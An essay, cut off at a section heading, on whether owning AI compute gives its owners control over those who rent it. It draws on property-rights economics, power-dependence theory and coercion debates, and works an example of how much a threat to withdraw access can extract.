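# Ownership of AI compute as a means of controlling its users

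## Compute, its owners and its users

Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run artificial intelligence, and the data centres that house, power and cool them. A small number of companies own most of it, and a very large number of people, firms and governments need it. An owner controls a user when it can get the user to act as the owner wishes on matters other than payment, such as whom the user serves or what it publishes. Setting a price and cutting off customers who do not pay is not enough, since any landlord can do that. Whether ownership gives an owner this control depends on how badly the user needs the machines, whether the owner can shut the user out, whether it can see what the user is doing, whether its threats are believable, and whether law and contract leave it free to carry them out.

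Developers need compute to train models on data and to run them. A model begins as a huge set of numbers, called weights, with more or less arbitrary values. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the correct output, and adjust the weights slightly, over and over. The trained weights are stored as a file, which chips load to answer requests, a process called inference. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, so weights matter almost as much as compute in determining who depends on whom. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Models vary enormously in size. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security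 (CNAS), a Washington think tank. About two-thirds of the government-backed models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion.

Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, estimated that training ChatGPT on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, would take about 288 years. He added that OpenAI, its developer, reportedly used 10,000 GPUs and finished in days. Running the trained model to answer requests, known as inference, takes far less compute per request but goes on continuously. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about evenly between research and training on one side and serving around a billion users on the other. This split matters for control because a developer that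 loses its machines halfway through a training run loses time and money, whereas one that loses its inference machines immediately has no product to offer.

### From the chip factory to the end user

No company in the industry makes everything it needs. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the supply chain into companies that design AI chips, fabricate them, deploy them to provide compute, and consume that compute. Fabricators depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys those machines and dominates fabrication. Nvidia, the American market leader in chip design, uses TSMC's factories, and so do its competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of the world's capacity for advanced logic, memory and packaging the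 leading designers use.

Data-centre owners buy the finished chips, often through firms that assemble them into servers. Cloud operators then rent the chips out. The operator is usually also the owner, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft also rents capacity from smaller specialist clouds and rents it on to its own customers. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from the clouds. Other firms build the developers' models into products such as customer-service lines or programs for reviewing contracts. The people who use these models have probably never heard of CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies from which OpenAI rents.

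So each party uses what the one before it supplies and, except at the end, supplies the one after. A model developer is both a user and a supplier. OpenAI rents nearly everything it runs on, and can cut off a firm whose product calls its models. One company can also hold several positions in the chain. Google designs its own AI chips (the TPUs), owns data centres, rents compute to outsiders and develops models through Google DeepMind. Anthropic, one of its big compute customers, sells models that compete with Google's. By September 2026 Google was also renting capacity from SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI. Asking whether "the owner" controls "the user" therefore means little without specifying which link in the chain is meant.

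### Four ways of getting compute

The user's position also depends on the terms on which it gets compute, particularly who ends up holding the machine and who holds the weights.

| Way of getting compute | Who holds the machine | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owning it | The user | The user |
| Leasing a whole site | The site's owner, with the tenant as sole occupant | The tenant, on the owner's machines |
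| Renting by the hour | The cloud provider, which shares the site among many customers | The customer, on the provider's machines |
| Calling a model over a network | The model's provider, or a cloud from which it rents | The model's provider |

A company that owns compute may not have the only claim to it. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of the compute it used, but outside parties had a share in some of its data centres. Epoch AI points out that companies also pledge chips as collateral for loans, so a creditor may have a claim on them.

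A developer can get exclusive use of a data centre without owning it by leasing the whole site. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. These terms deserve some caution because they come from ClawdBytes (2026), a digest of an Epoch AI article. Epoch AI's own September update confirms that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic but gives no price.

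Most customers rent in smaller amounts from a public cloud, which is open to anyone who pays. The customer picks a location and a type of chip, loads its data and software, and stops paying when it stops using them. The customer owns its model's weights, but they are kept on the provider's storage. A customer who loses access keeps its model only if it has a copy somewhere else, and the same is true of the tenant of a whole site.

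Someone who uses a model through an application programming interface (API) holds neither the machine nor the weights. It can be hard to say who the supplier is, because the large clouds sell access to developers' models alongside their own services, under deals that differ. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute plus a share of the revenue, while OpenAI, until 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. The cloud was therefore running OpenAI's models on its own machines, at its own expense, for its own customers.

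A user who downloads an open-weight model holds the weights and can run the model on machines it owns, leases or rents, so these models fit more than one category in the table.

### Who owns the machines

Few companies own large amounts of compute, partly because it is so expensive. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assembled data on some 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones roughly doubled each year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power. Over the same years, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% to 80%, and the public sector's share fell below 20%.

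The best recent figures for ownership by company come from Epoch AI, which bases them on chip makers' revenue, company filings and analysts' estimates. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same number for an H100, then multiplying by the quantity of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure how well a chip performs on real work, which seriously limits comparisons between, for example, Nvidia and Huawei chips.

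Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American firms.

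The developers of the most advanced models come out quite differently, because several of them own almost nothing. Epoch AI's estimates of what each was using in December 2025 carry wide margins:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
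| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about six million, against a world total of about twenty million if Google's five million is a quarter of it. Epoch AI had separately judged that the leading developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to other cloud customers and to uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google. This slightly helps a developer in a dispute with the owner of its compute, because there are many other machines, though the figures don't indicate that any of them are idle.

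Estimates of each country's share are less reliable, and one often-repeated figure comes from a single dataset. Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* cites that work for its statement that 90% of the compute needed for frontier AI (the most advanced models) is in the two countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite CNAS in *Sovereign by necessity* and write that two countries "control" about 90%. The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, let alone who controls it.

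A newer estimate based on customs records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* dates to October 2026, is that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That is about twice China's share in the ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. That would put China's total near two million, about a tenth of the world's twenty million, so the two sets of figures may well agree.

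Governments elsewhere have responded by paying for their own compute and models, usually under the name "sovereign AI". CNAS's index of these projects had counted 184 in 67 countries by June 2026, up from one in January 2023. About 59% are for infrastructure such as data centres. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, four-fifths of those involve an American company, and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The spending figures are rougher because they mix announced plans with money already spent, but the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, surveyed the sovereignty packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google,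 Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments. It similarly found that they increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often change the form of a country's dependence.

### Location, operator and state

Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map the physical locations of cloud compute for AI. In October 2023 they went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and listed every cloud region, meaning a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can select by location. For each region they noted which of five Nvidia chips a customer could get: the H100 (2023), the A100 (2020), the V100 (2017), and two versions that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies.

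They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of these, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. H100s, which are more advanced GPUs, were available in nine regions, with eight in the United States, one in the Netherlands and none in China.

From this they divided the world into a "Compute North", whose chips are suited to training, a "Compute South", whose chips are better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts", which host no public cloud AI compute. Most countries are deserts. If the A100 marks the line between North and South, their country table has 17 countries in the North and 13 in the South. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced chips, and Switzerland are both in the South.

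The census counted regions but could not count chips, which is a major and acknowledged limitation. Cloud companies keep chip quantities secret, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts the same as one with many thousands. The people interviewed for the census generally expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the count suggests. The count also leaves out Google's TPUs and the private clusters of companies such as Meta, and it is out of date. A newer Oxford census, which ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported, found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, and 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training.

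Lehdonvirta and colleagues were interested in location because a state can enforce its rules more easily on machines within its territory. But the company that runs the machines may answer to a different state. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a follow-up paper by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, therefore examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chip vendors. The location, owner and vendor can each involve a different country. In the CNAS index, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud belongs to a department of the emirate's government and uses infrastructure from the local group G42. Oracle, an American company, operates it with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Emirati law applies to the building, and American law applies to the operator and the chip supplier. In 2023, Lehdonvirta had described the same pattern in Europe,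 where France and Germany launched national clouds that local firms delivered in partnership with Google and Microsoft. He thought local control of them was largely nominal.

Conversely, Chinese companies rent compute abroad in data centres that may not belong to any Chinese firm. A state that can command the provider may be able to restrict access wherever the machines or customers are. In June 2026, the United States told Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off worldwide.

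## The argument that ownership gives control

Several parties had some hold over the people who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic ran the models, Amazon and Google owned most of the machines it used, and the American government set the terms. In such a case, it is easy to state loosely the claim that whoever owns compute controls its users, so it helps to begin with what an owner has.

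### What an owner has

Contracts never cover everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built an economic theory of the firm on this fact. They divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the rest. They define the owner as whoever holds the residual rights. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the press decides whether the run happens. A printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets a larger share of the money from the extra copies.

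An AI developer could be in the publisher's position if it rents 10,000 chips for three months to train a model and then needs a fourth month. If the contract has no clause on extensions, the chips' owner can let the developer finish, charge it more, or give the chips to someone else. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk investment to force better terms.

Grossman and Hart add that ownership is never absolute. A firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine that secures a loan, and a government can take rights away by force. Hart and Moore (1990) emphasise in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that the right to control an asset differs from the right to its profits. An investor who receives a tenth of a data centre's profits may have no say in who uses it.

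In Hart and Moore's model, an owner's only right is to exclude other people from the asset. They argue that this right over things can lead indirectly to control over people. A worker who needs a machine to be productive will have to bargain with its owner over access later, and so has a reason to act partly in the owner's interest now.

Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to this customer and nothing to anyone else. The three can't write a long-term contract, so they divide the 240 after the chef has learned the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the others. An equal split gives him 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef and the customer can replace the skipper with any other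 skipper. The two split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

This is a weak form of control, because the chef profits from what he does, does not object to it, and would do the same if he owned the yacht. But the example shows that expecting to need access later can change what someone does now, and the argument about compute relies on that.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the same theory to a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches, and ask when it is more efficient for headquarters to own everything. Central ownership multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, because headquarters can coordinate the branches. It also removes what the manager could have earned alone, which is a fraction α of what the manager and headquarters can produce together with the manager's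 own assets. A manager has a stronger incentive to invest under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership. If managers can achieve a fifth of the joint result alone, a λ above 1.6 is enough to make central ownership more efficient. If they can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

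The managers for whom central ownership is most clearly efficient also have the weakest alternatives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a central hub can withhold access to the whole network, while a local manager can withhold only their own assets. A cloud company that supplies a customer's chips, storage and models is in a similar position to the hub.

### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the sociological definition of power that fits this subject best. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach those goals without A. Emerson sets A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). He leaves how the two components of dependence combine as an empirical question.

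Emerson argues that power belongs to a relation between particular parties, so saying that Microsoft has power over AI tells us little until we know over whom. OpenAI depends on Microsoft for machines, and Microsoft depends to some extent on OpenAI for rent. Microsoft's advantage is the difference between these two degrees of dependence. If they depended on each other equally, neither would have an advantage, but Emerson thinks each could still have a great deal of control over the other.

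An owner may have power in this sense for years without making a demand. It becomes visible only when the owner asks for something the user doesn't want to do. Emerson also doesn't limit it to the subject of the relationship. If one person depends on another for love and respect, he says, the other might draw them into crime. By the same reasoning, a developer that depends on a cloud company for chips might agree to a demand unrelated to chips, such as dropping a customer whom the company's owner dislikes.

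Dependence can arise without ownership. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argue that regulating people's access to a critical resource can be a better way to give them power than making them owners. This is because power from access depends more on making the right investment than power from ownership does, and ownership can weaken the incentive to specialise. A firm's managers can therefore hold power over its staff by deciding who works with what, even though shareholders own the firm.

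The legal owners may even lack power. Rajan and Zingales's *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* gives the example of Maurice Saatchi, the chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When institutional investors tried to cut his pay, he left and took key executives and some important clients with him. Those people had got used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, which gave him power over them that the investors could not buy.

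Rajan and Zingales think such cases have become more common because finance is easier to get, so managers who want to leave can borrow to replicate their employer's plant and equipment. This is a serious reason to doubt that owning chips gives anyone lasting power, since chips are standard products that a rich developer can buy. I think the objection is weaker in the short run, because someone who loses a cluster of 100,000 connected chips has to find a building, a power supply and a network as well as new chips, and because five companies hold most of the world's AI compute.

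For compute, ownership is title to the machines and the residual rights that come with it. An owner's power over a user is the most it could make that user do or give up against the user's wishes. Control is the use of that power to decide what the user does in matters other than payment. An owner has no power if nobody wants its machines. An owner that could dictate to its users but only collects rent has power but does not exercise control. If a user turns away military customers because its founders are pacifists, the owner has not controlled that user, even if the owner wanted the same thing.

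### When a price becomes a condition on conduct

A monopolist can use all its power to raise the price, without caring what the buyer does afterwards. For example, a provider might rent a cluster to a developer for $10 million a month, when the developer's next best arrangement would leave it $4 million a month worse off. The provider could raise the rent by up to $4 million a month and the developer would stay. This is market power but not control, because the developer remains free to use the cluster as it likes.

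Now suppose the provider leaves the rent at $10 million but tells the developer to stop serving one of the provider's competitors, which would cost the developer $3 million a month in profit. The developer agrees, because moving would cost it more. It can now rent the cluster at that price only if it treats a third party as the provider wants.

With the condition, the provider can raise the rent by only $1 million a month instead of $4 million. The condition therefore makes sense only if shutting out the competitor is worth more than $3 million a month to the provider. A provider that only wants as much money as possible from this developer will usually just raise the price. Conditions on conduct are more likely if a contract or regulator has fixed the price, if the user has no more money to give, or if the owner wants something that the user's money can't buy.

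Companies in other markets do accept certain behavior from their customers in place of money. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy 2026) describes how social networks prevent their users from connecting to people on rival networks, so that leaving means losing contact with everyone there. Users therefore benefit from staying, and the platform extracts that benefit by collecting data on them and watching what they do.

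Cloud and model providers also attach conditions in their terms of service. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that these terms can define what research is allowed, what content is acceptable and when the provider may suspend an account. He calls this private governance when the decisions matter to society and the people affected can't easily negotiate them. Many of these terms forbid things that most customers don't want to do anyway, such as fraud, so those customers have no reason to resist them. A ban on research that a university wants to pursue is a better example of control.

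### Whether withholding is coercion

The competitor example raises the question of whether the provider has coerced the developer or simply set the terms on which it would trade. Hale's *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) gives the classic argument that owners do coerce. It reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted governments to prevent private compulsion and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone.

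Hale argues that when a government protects property, it stops people from taking things by violence and also places non-owners under a legal duty not to use them, even peacefully, without the owner's consent. The owner can lift this duty or keep it in force. A non-owner may therefore obey the owner to avoid the consequences of the duty, as long as obeying is less unpleasant. The stakes can be trivial, as when someone pays five cents for a bag of peanuts, but they can also be serious. A worker with no money or land cannot legally eat anyone's food, farm anyone's land or use anyone's equipment without permission, and so has to accept some employer's terms or starve.

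The same reasoning applies to a developer that owns no chips. No law forbids it to train a model, but every suitable chip belongs to someone, and courts and police will stop the developer from using any of them without the owner's consent.

Hale thinks there are limits to what owners can demand. An employer's threat is more effective the harder it is to find another job, and workers and customers can apply pressure by withholding labour and money. He regards nearly all incomes as the result of coercion, and writes that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". His account is rather indiscriminate, since it covers the seller of peanuts as well as the only employer in town. Emerson's idea of dependence distinguishes better between them.

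The reply is that refusing to supply something isn't coercion, because it leaves the other person no worse off than if the supplier had never existed. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives a rights-based version of this reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argues that someone left with only bad options by other people's actions still chooses voluntarily if those people had a right to act as they did. On this view, a company that has a right to keep its chips to itself doesn't coerce anyone by doing so.

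Hale had already objected to definitions of this kind. If coercion means threatening to do something illegal, every legal system forbids it by definition, and it is pointless to ask whether a particular system allows it. If it means threatening to do something morally wrong, we can't use the word to explain why the threat is wrong. He also doubted that harming someone is importantly different from failing to help. A motorist who won't steer around a pedestrian unless the pedestrian pays him a thousand dollars is only refusing to act, but most people would call that a threat.

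Defenders of the reply can point out, however, that the motorist has a duty to steer. Suppose a provider tells a developer partway through a contract to drop a customer or lose its machines. The provider owes the developer those machines, so this is a threat even on Nozick's view. If the provider says the same thing when the contract is up for renewal, it owes the developer nothing, so on Nozick's view it is just bargaining, even though the developer may lose as much.

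### The only water hole in the desert

Nozick's own example raises a problem for both positions. The owner of the only water hole in a desert offers a thirsty traveller water in return for a year's work. If refusing to supply is never coercion, his offer isn't coercive, because without his water hole the traveller would have died anyway. Very few people would accept this conclusion, and Nozick doesn't defend the owner. He holds that nobody may take the only water hole and charge what they like, and that the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because the others dry up.

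His reason is that private ownership must not leave other people worse off than they would be if the thing had stayed unowned. The right comparison is therefore with a desert where the water hole is unowned and the traveller simply drinks. The reply then works, but only because it denies that the owner has a full right to refuse. Hale reaches the same verdict more directly, since property law keeps the traveller from the water. The weakness of his account is that he would also have to call it coercion if there were a hundred water holes and the owner charged five cents a bottle, although he could say the coercion was very slight.

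Compute may not resemble the water hole. Nozick contrasts the water hole with a drug that a medical researcher makes from easily available chemicals and will sell only on his own terms. Other people are no worse off than if he had never made it. Data centres are like the drug in that someone had to make them. But a company that buys most of a year's supply of advanced chips, or takes a region's last available grid connection, leaves less for everyone else, which is closer to taking the water hole.

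The traveller will work for the year whether or not philosophers call the offer coercive, so the owner's control doesn't depend on whether they do. The moral question matters for what the law should allow owners to do, and so for how much discretion they have.

### Control over what AI pursues

Kasy makes the broader claim that control of the inputs to AI gives control over what AI is for. He defines AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective, and argues that most public disputes about AI are really about the choice of objective. When software screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, for example, people object to its purpose, even if it works as intended. He calls data, compute, expertise and energy the means of prediction, and says that in practice the people who control them choose the objectives. He wants people affected by AI decisions to have a say through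 bodies such as randomly selected panels, similar to juries.

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then train it further to produce answers that human raters approve of. Kasy argues that the owner's values enter most explicitly at the second stage. His example is Grok, the chatbot controlled by Elon Musk, which he says was regularly producing far-right and antisemitic posts when he wrote.

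Grok is weak evidence about owners of compute, because its developer, xAI, also owned most of the machines it used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, and their own staff decide what the models learn to do. A company that owns one of four necessary inputs can stop a project by withholding that input, but it can choose the project's objective only if it can make the developer change it. When the owner of compute isn't the developer, Kasy's claim therefore depends on whether a threat to withdraw the machines would work.

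His account of how models improve also suggests that some threats would be fairly weak. He cites an estimate from Google DeepMind researchers that the part of a language model's error that depends on its size is inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power of 0.34. If losing half of its training compute forced a developer to halve the size of its model, that part of the error would grow by about 27%. Losing half of its inference compute would be more serious, because the developer could then answer only about half as many requests.

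### The five premises

The argument that ownership gives control can now be set out in full.

1. **Dependence:** the user would lose more by losing access to the compute than by doing what the owner asks.
2. **Exclusion:** the owner can withdraw access.
3. **Observation:** the owner can tell whether the user has complied.
4. **Credibility:** the owner can afford to carry out the threat.
5. **Discretion:** the owner decides whether to withdraw access, and nobody above it makes that decision.

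If all five of these are true, the owner can control the user, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false.

A start-up that rents eight chips to adapt an open-weight model and keeps copies of its files elsewhere does not depend on its provider. If the provider tells it to stop selling to trade unions, it can move to another cloud the same afternoon. An owner can also control a user in small matters but not in large ones. A newspaper that relies on one company's model to search its archive might agree to display the company's logo, but it would probably give up the search tool rather than drop an investigation into the company.

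An owner may be unable to exclude users from its assets. If a leasing company owns chips in a foreign data centre that the tenant runs and guards, and it can neither disable them remotely nor get the local courts to help recover them, the tenant can ignore its instructions. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* assumes that owners can exclude others from their assets. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* criticises that school of economics for assuming that owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly, even though measuring and policing the use of an asset costs money and other people may capture part of its value.

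An owner can't make access depend on obedience if it can't tell whether the user obeys. Suppose a provider forbids a tenant to train models for arms manufacturers, but can see only how many chips the tenant is using and how much power they draw. A tenant that complies is then as likely to lose its machines as one that doesn't, so it gains nothing by complying. Some conduct is public, such as releasing a model's weights, and the owner can learn of it from the news. Grossman and Hart assume that ownership doesn't in itself make anything new observable, because a firm could audit a separate company in the same way as its own subsidiary. They do allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case the owner would have it by default.

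An owner's threat to expel a tenant may not be credible. For example, a small cloud company might have large loans and get most of its revenue from one tenant. If it threatens to expel that tenant over an advertisement that its chairman dislikes, the tenant will ignore the threat, knowing that the company would miss its next loan payment without the tenant's revenue. The threat's effect depends on what the tenant believes, so a company that is bluffing has control for as long as its tenant doesn't find out.

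A provider can lack discretion over whom it serves in two ways. It may not be allowed to carry out its threat, because a regulator requires it to serve every paying customer on equal terms or a court orders it to keep supplying a customer until the contract ends. Or someone else may make the decision. If a ministry tells the provider which customers to cut off, those customers have a reason to please the ministry, and the provider only carries out the decision.

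Marciniak's conditions for when private governance most endangers people's rights overlap with these premises. The conditions are that the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and there is no effective review. The first two together make users dependent on the provider, and the lack of review gives it discretion. Opacity harms users' rights but does little to help the provider control them, since users can't follow a rule they don't know about.

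Legal title to the machines helps establish only two of the five premises, exclusion and discretion. Dependence comes from scarcity and the difficulty of switching providers, observation from monitoring, and credibility from the owner's finances. A company that operates machines for a passive investor might satisfy all five premises without owning any chips.

The premises also assume that a user who complies will keep its access. A user may doubt this if the owner has complete discretion, because the owner could make another demand the following month. Emerson noticed the same problem in personal relationships, where someone who gives in to one demand is still vulnerable to the next. An owner that wants lasting control may therefore have to give up some of its discretion by promising not to use all of its power, for example in a long contract.

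Emerson also expected the use of power to provoke attempts to reduce it, and he identified four ways an unequal relationship can become more equal. A developer could decide that it doesn't need such large models, or build up a second source of compute. The owner could come to value the developer more as a tenant, perhaps because the developer's name attracts other customers. Or the owner could lose its alternatives, for example if its tenants agreed not to rent any machines it had taken away from one of them.

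## How much a threat to withdraw access can extract

A user depends on an owner if losing the compute would be worse for the user than doing what the owner asks. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country similarly gains power over a trading partner from its ability to interrupt their trade. The more time, money and disruption finding a substitute would take, the more the partner will concede to keep trading.

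Hirschman was writing about Nazi Germany, which had arranged its trade between the wars to gain leverage over its neighbours. He rejected the argument that trade is politically harmless because both sides choose it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, summarise his reply as saying that benefits can be mutual without being symmetrical. When a small company rents chips from Google, both gain, but Google would lose very little if the deal ended.

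Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, which squares each partner's share and adds the results. Economists now use a version of it to measure competition between firms. A developer that rents everything from one provider would score 1, and one that splits its spending equally among four would score 0.25. The index is a rough guide to dependence at best, because two developers can score 1 even though one could switch providers in a day and the other would need a year.

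### The most a user would give up

A better measure starts with the user's choice. Let V be what the user earns with access over some period, and O its outside option, meaning what it would earn over the same period without access. Let p be the chance that the owner carries out its threat if the user refuses, and C the cost of complying. A user that complies gets V − C. A user that refuses gets O with probability p and V with probability 1 − p. It is better off complying if V − C is at least pO + (1 − p)V, which simplifies to:

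**C ≤ p(V − O)**

The right-hand side is the owner's leverage, the largest loss the user would accept to keep access. That loss could be a payment, the profit from a customer the owner wants the user to drop, or the value the user places on publishing something the owner dislikes.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, derive almost the same condition for governments that threaten foreign firms and countries. Their p is the chance that the punishment takes effect, since targets can sometimes get around it. Russia, for example, seems to have kept buying many Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia after the 2022 sanctions. In their model, p can also represent bargaining power. At p = 1 the threatening country can push its target down to its outside option, and at p = 0 it can demand nothing.

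Both V and O can change. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), a response to that chapter, treats the subject as a bargaining problem in which both the value of agreeing and the value of refusing can be manipulated. An owner can raise V by improving its service, or lower O by making it harder to use anyone else's.

If a user who complies may still lose access, with probability q, the most the user would give up falls to (p − q)(V − O). An owner that always cuts off users who refuse, but also mistakenly cuts off a tenth of those who comply, has a tenth less leverage. If the owner can't tell who has complied, p equals q and it has no leverage.

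### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm earns $100 million a year, spread evenly, from a product that runs on a rented model. If the provider cuts it off, the firm will earn nothing for three months while it rebuilds the product on another company's model. After that it will earn 10% less because the replacement is worse. The move will also cost $5 million. Over the first year, the firm loses $25 million during the gap, $7.5 million over the other nine months and $5 million on the move, a total of $37.5 million. Its outside option is therefore $62.5 million.

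Suppose instead that the firm has a second supplier ready and has already adapted its product to that supplier's model. It loses $3.8 million from two weeks of downtime and $9.6 million from earning 10% less over the other fifty weeks, or about $13.5 million in total. If both suppliers withdraw together and there is no third, it loses the whole $100 million.

| Situation | Leverage if the threat is certain (p = 1) | Leverage if p = 0.5 |
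|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $37.5 million | $18.75 million |
| Second supplier ready | $13.5 million | $6.7 million |
| Both suppliers act together | $100 million | $50 million |

If the provider demanded that it drop a customer worth $15 million a year in profit, the firm with one supplier would obey even if it thought there was only a 50% chance of losing access, while the firm with a second supplier would refuse even if it was sure of losing access.

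Each extra week of downtime costs the firm with one supplier about $1.7 million more than a week on the inferior model. If the firm could switch instantly and for free, it would still be $10 million a year worse off. Most of the provider's leverage over this firm therefore comes from the speed of the cut-off. If the provider had to keep the service running for three months while the firm rebuilt its product, the firm would lose $12.5 million, a third of its loss from an immediate cut-off.

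The one-year figures also overstate what an owner could extract every year. Leaving costs the firm $37.5 million in the first year but only $10 million in each year after that, if the replacement never improves. The three-year total is $57.5 million, so the firm would rather leave than give up more than about $19 million a year. Over ten years the limit is just under $13 million a year. Clayton and colleagues point out in their 2025 chapter that a target that refuses also escapes future demands, so threats that work by making refusal painful are partly self-defeating when the relationship continues.

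Owners have to guess how much each user would lose, so a rational owner may end up carrying out some threats. Suppose half of a provider's customers would each lose $37.5 million if cut off and the other half would each lose $13.5 million, and the provider can't tell them apart. If it makes a demand that costs each customer $13 million, all of them comply. If the demand costs $37 million, half refuse and lose access. But if the provider gains as much as a complying customer gives up, the larger demand brings in an average of $18.5 million per customer instead of $13 million, so it is the better choice unless cutting off the other half costs the provider more than the extra gain.

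Leverage is hard to study because outsiders see nothing when it works. If an owner judges a user's position correctly, the user complies, or changes its behaviour before the owner asks. Visible cut-offs are therefore a biased sample of threats, since they mostly show the ones that failed. They also include measures never meant as threats. Clayton and colleagues note that Western governments may have imposed the 2022 sanctions on Russia to weaken its economy as well as to punish it for ignoring a warning.

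### Why joint threats beat separate ones

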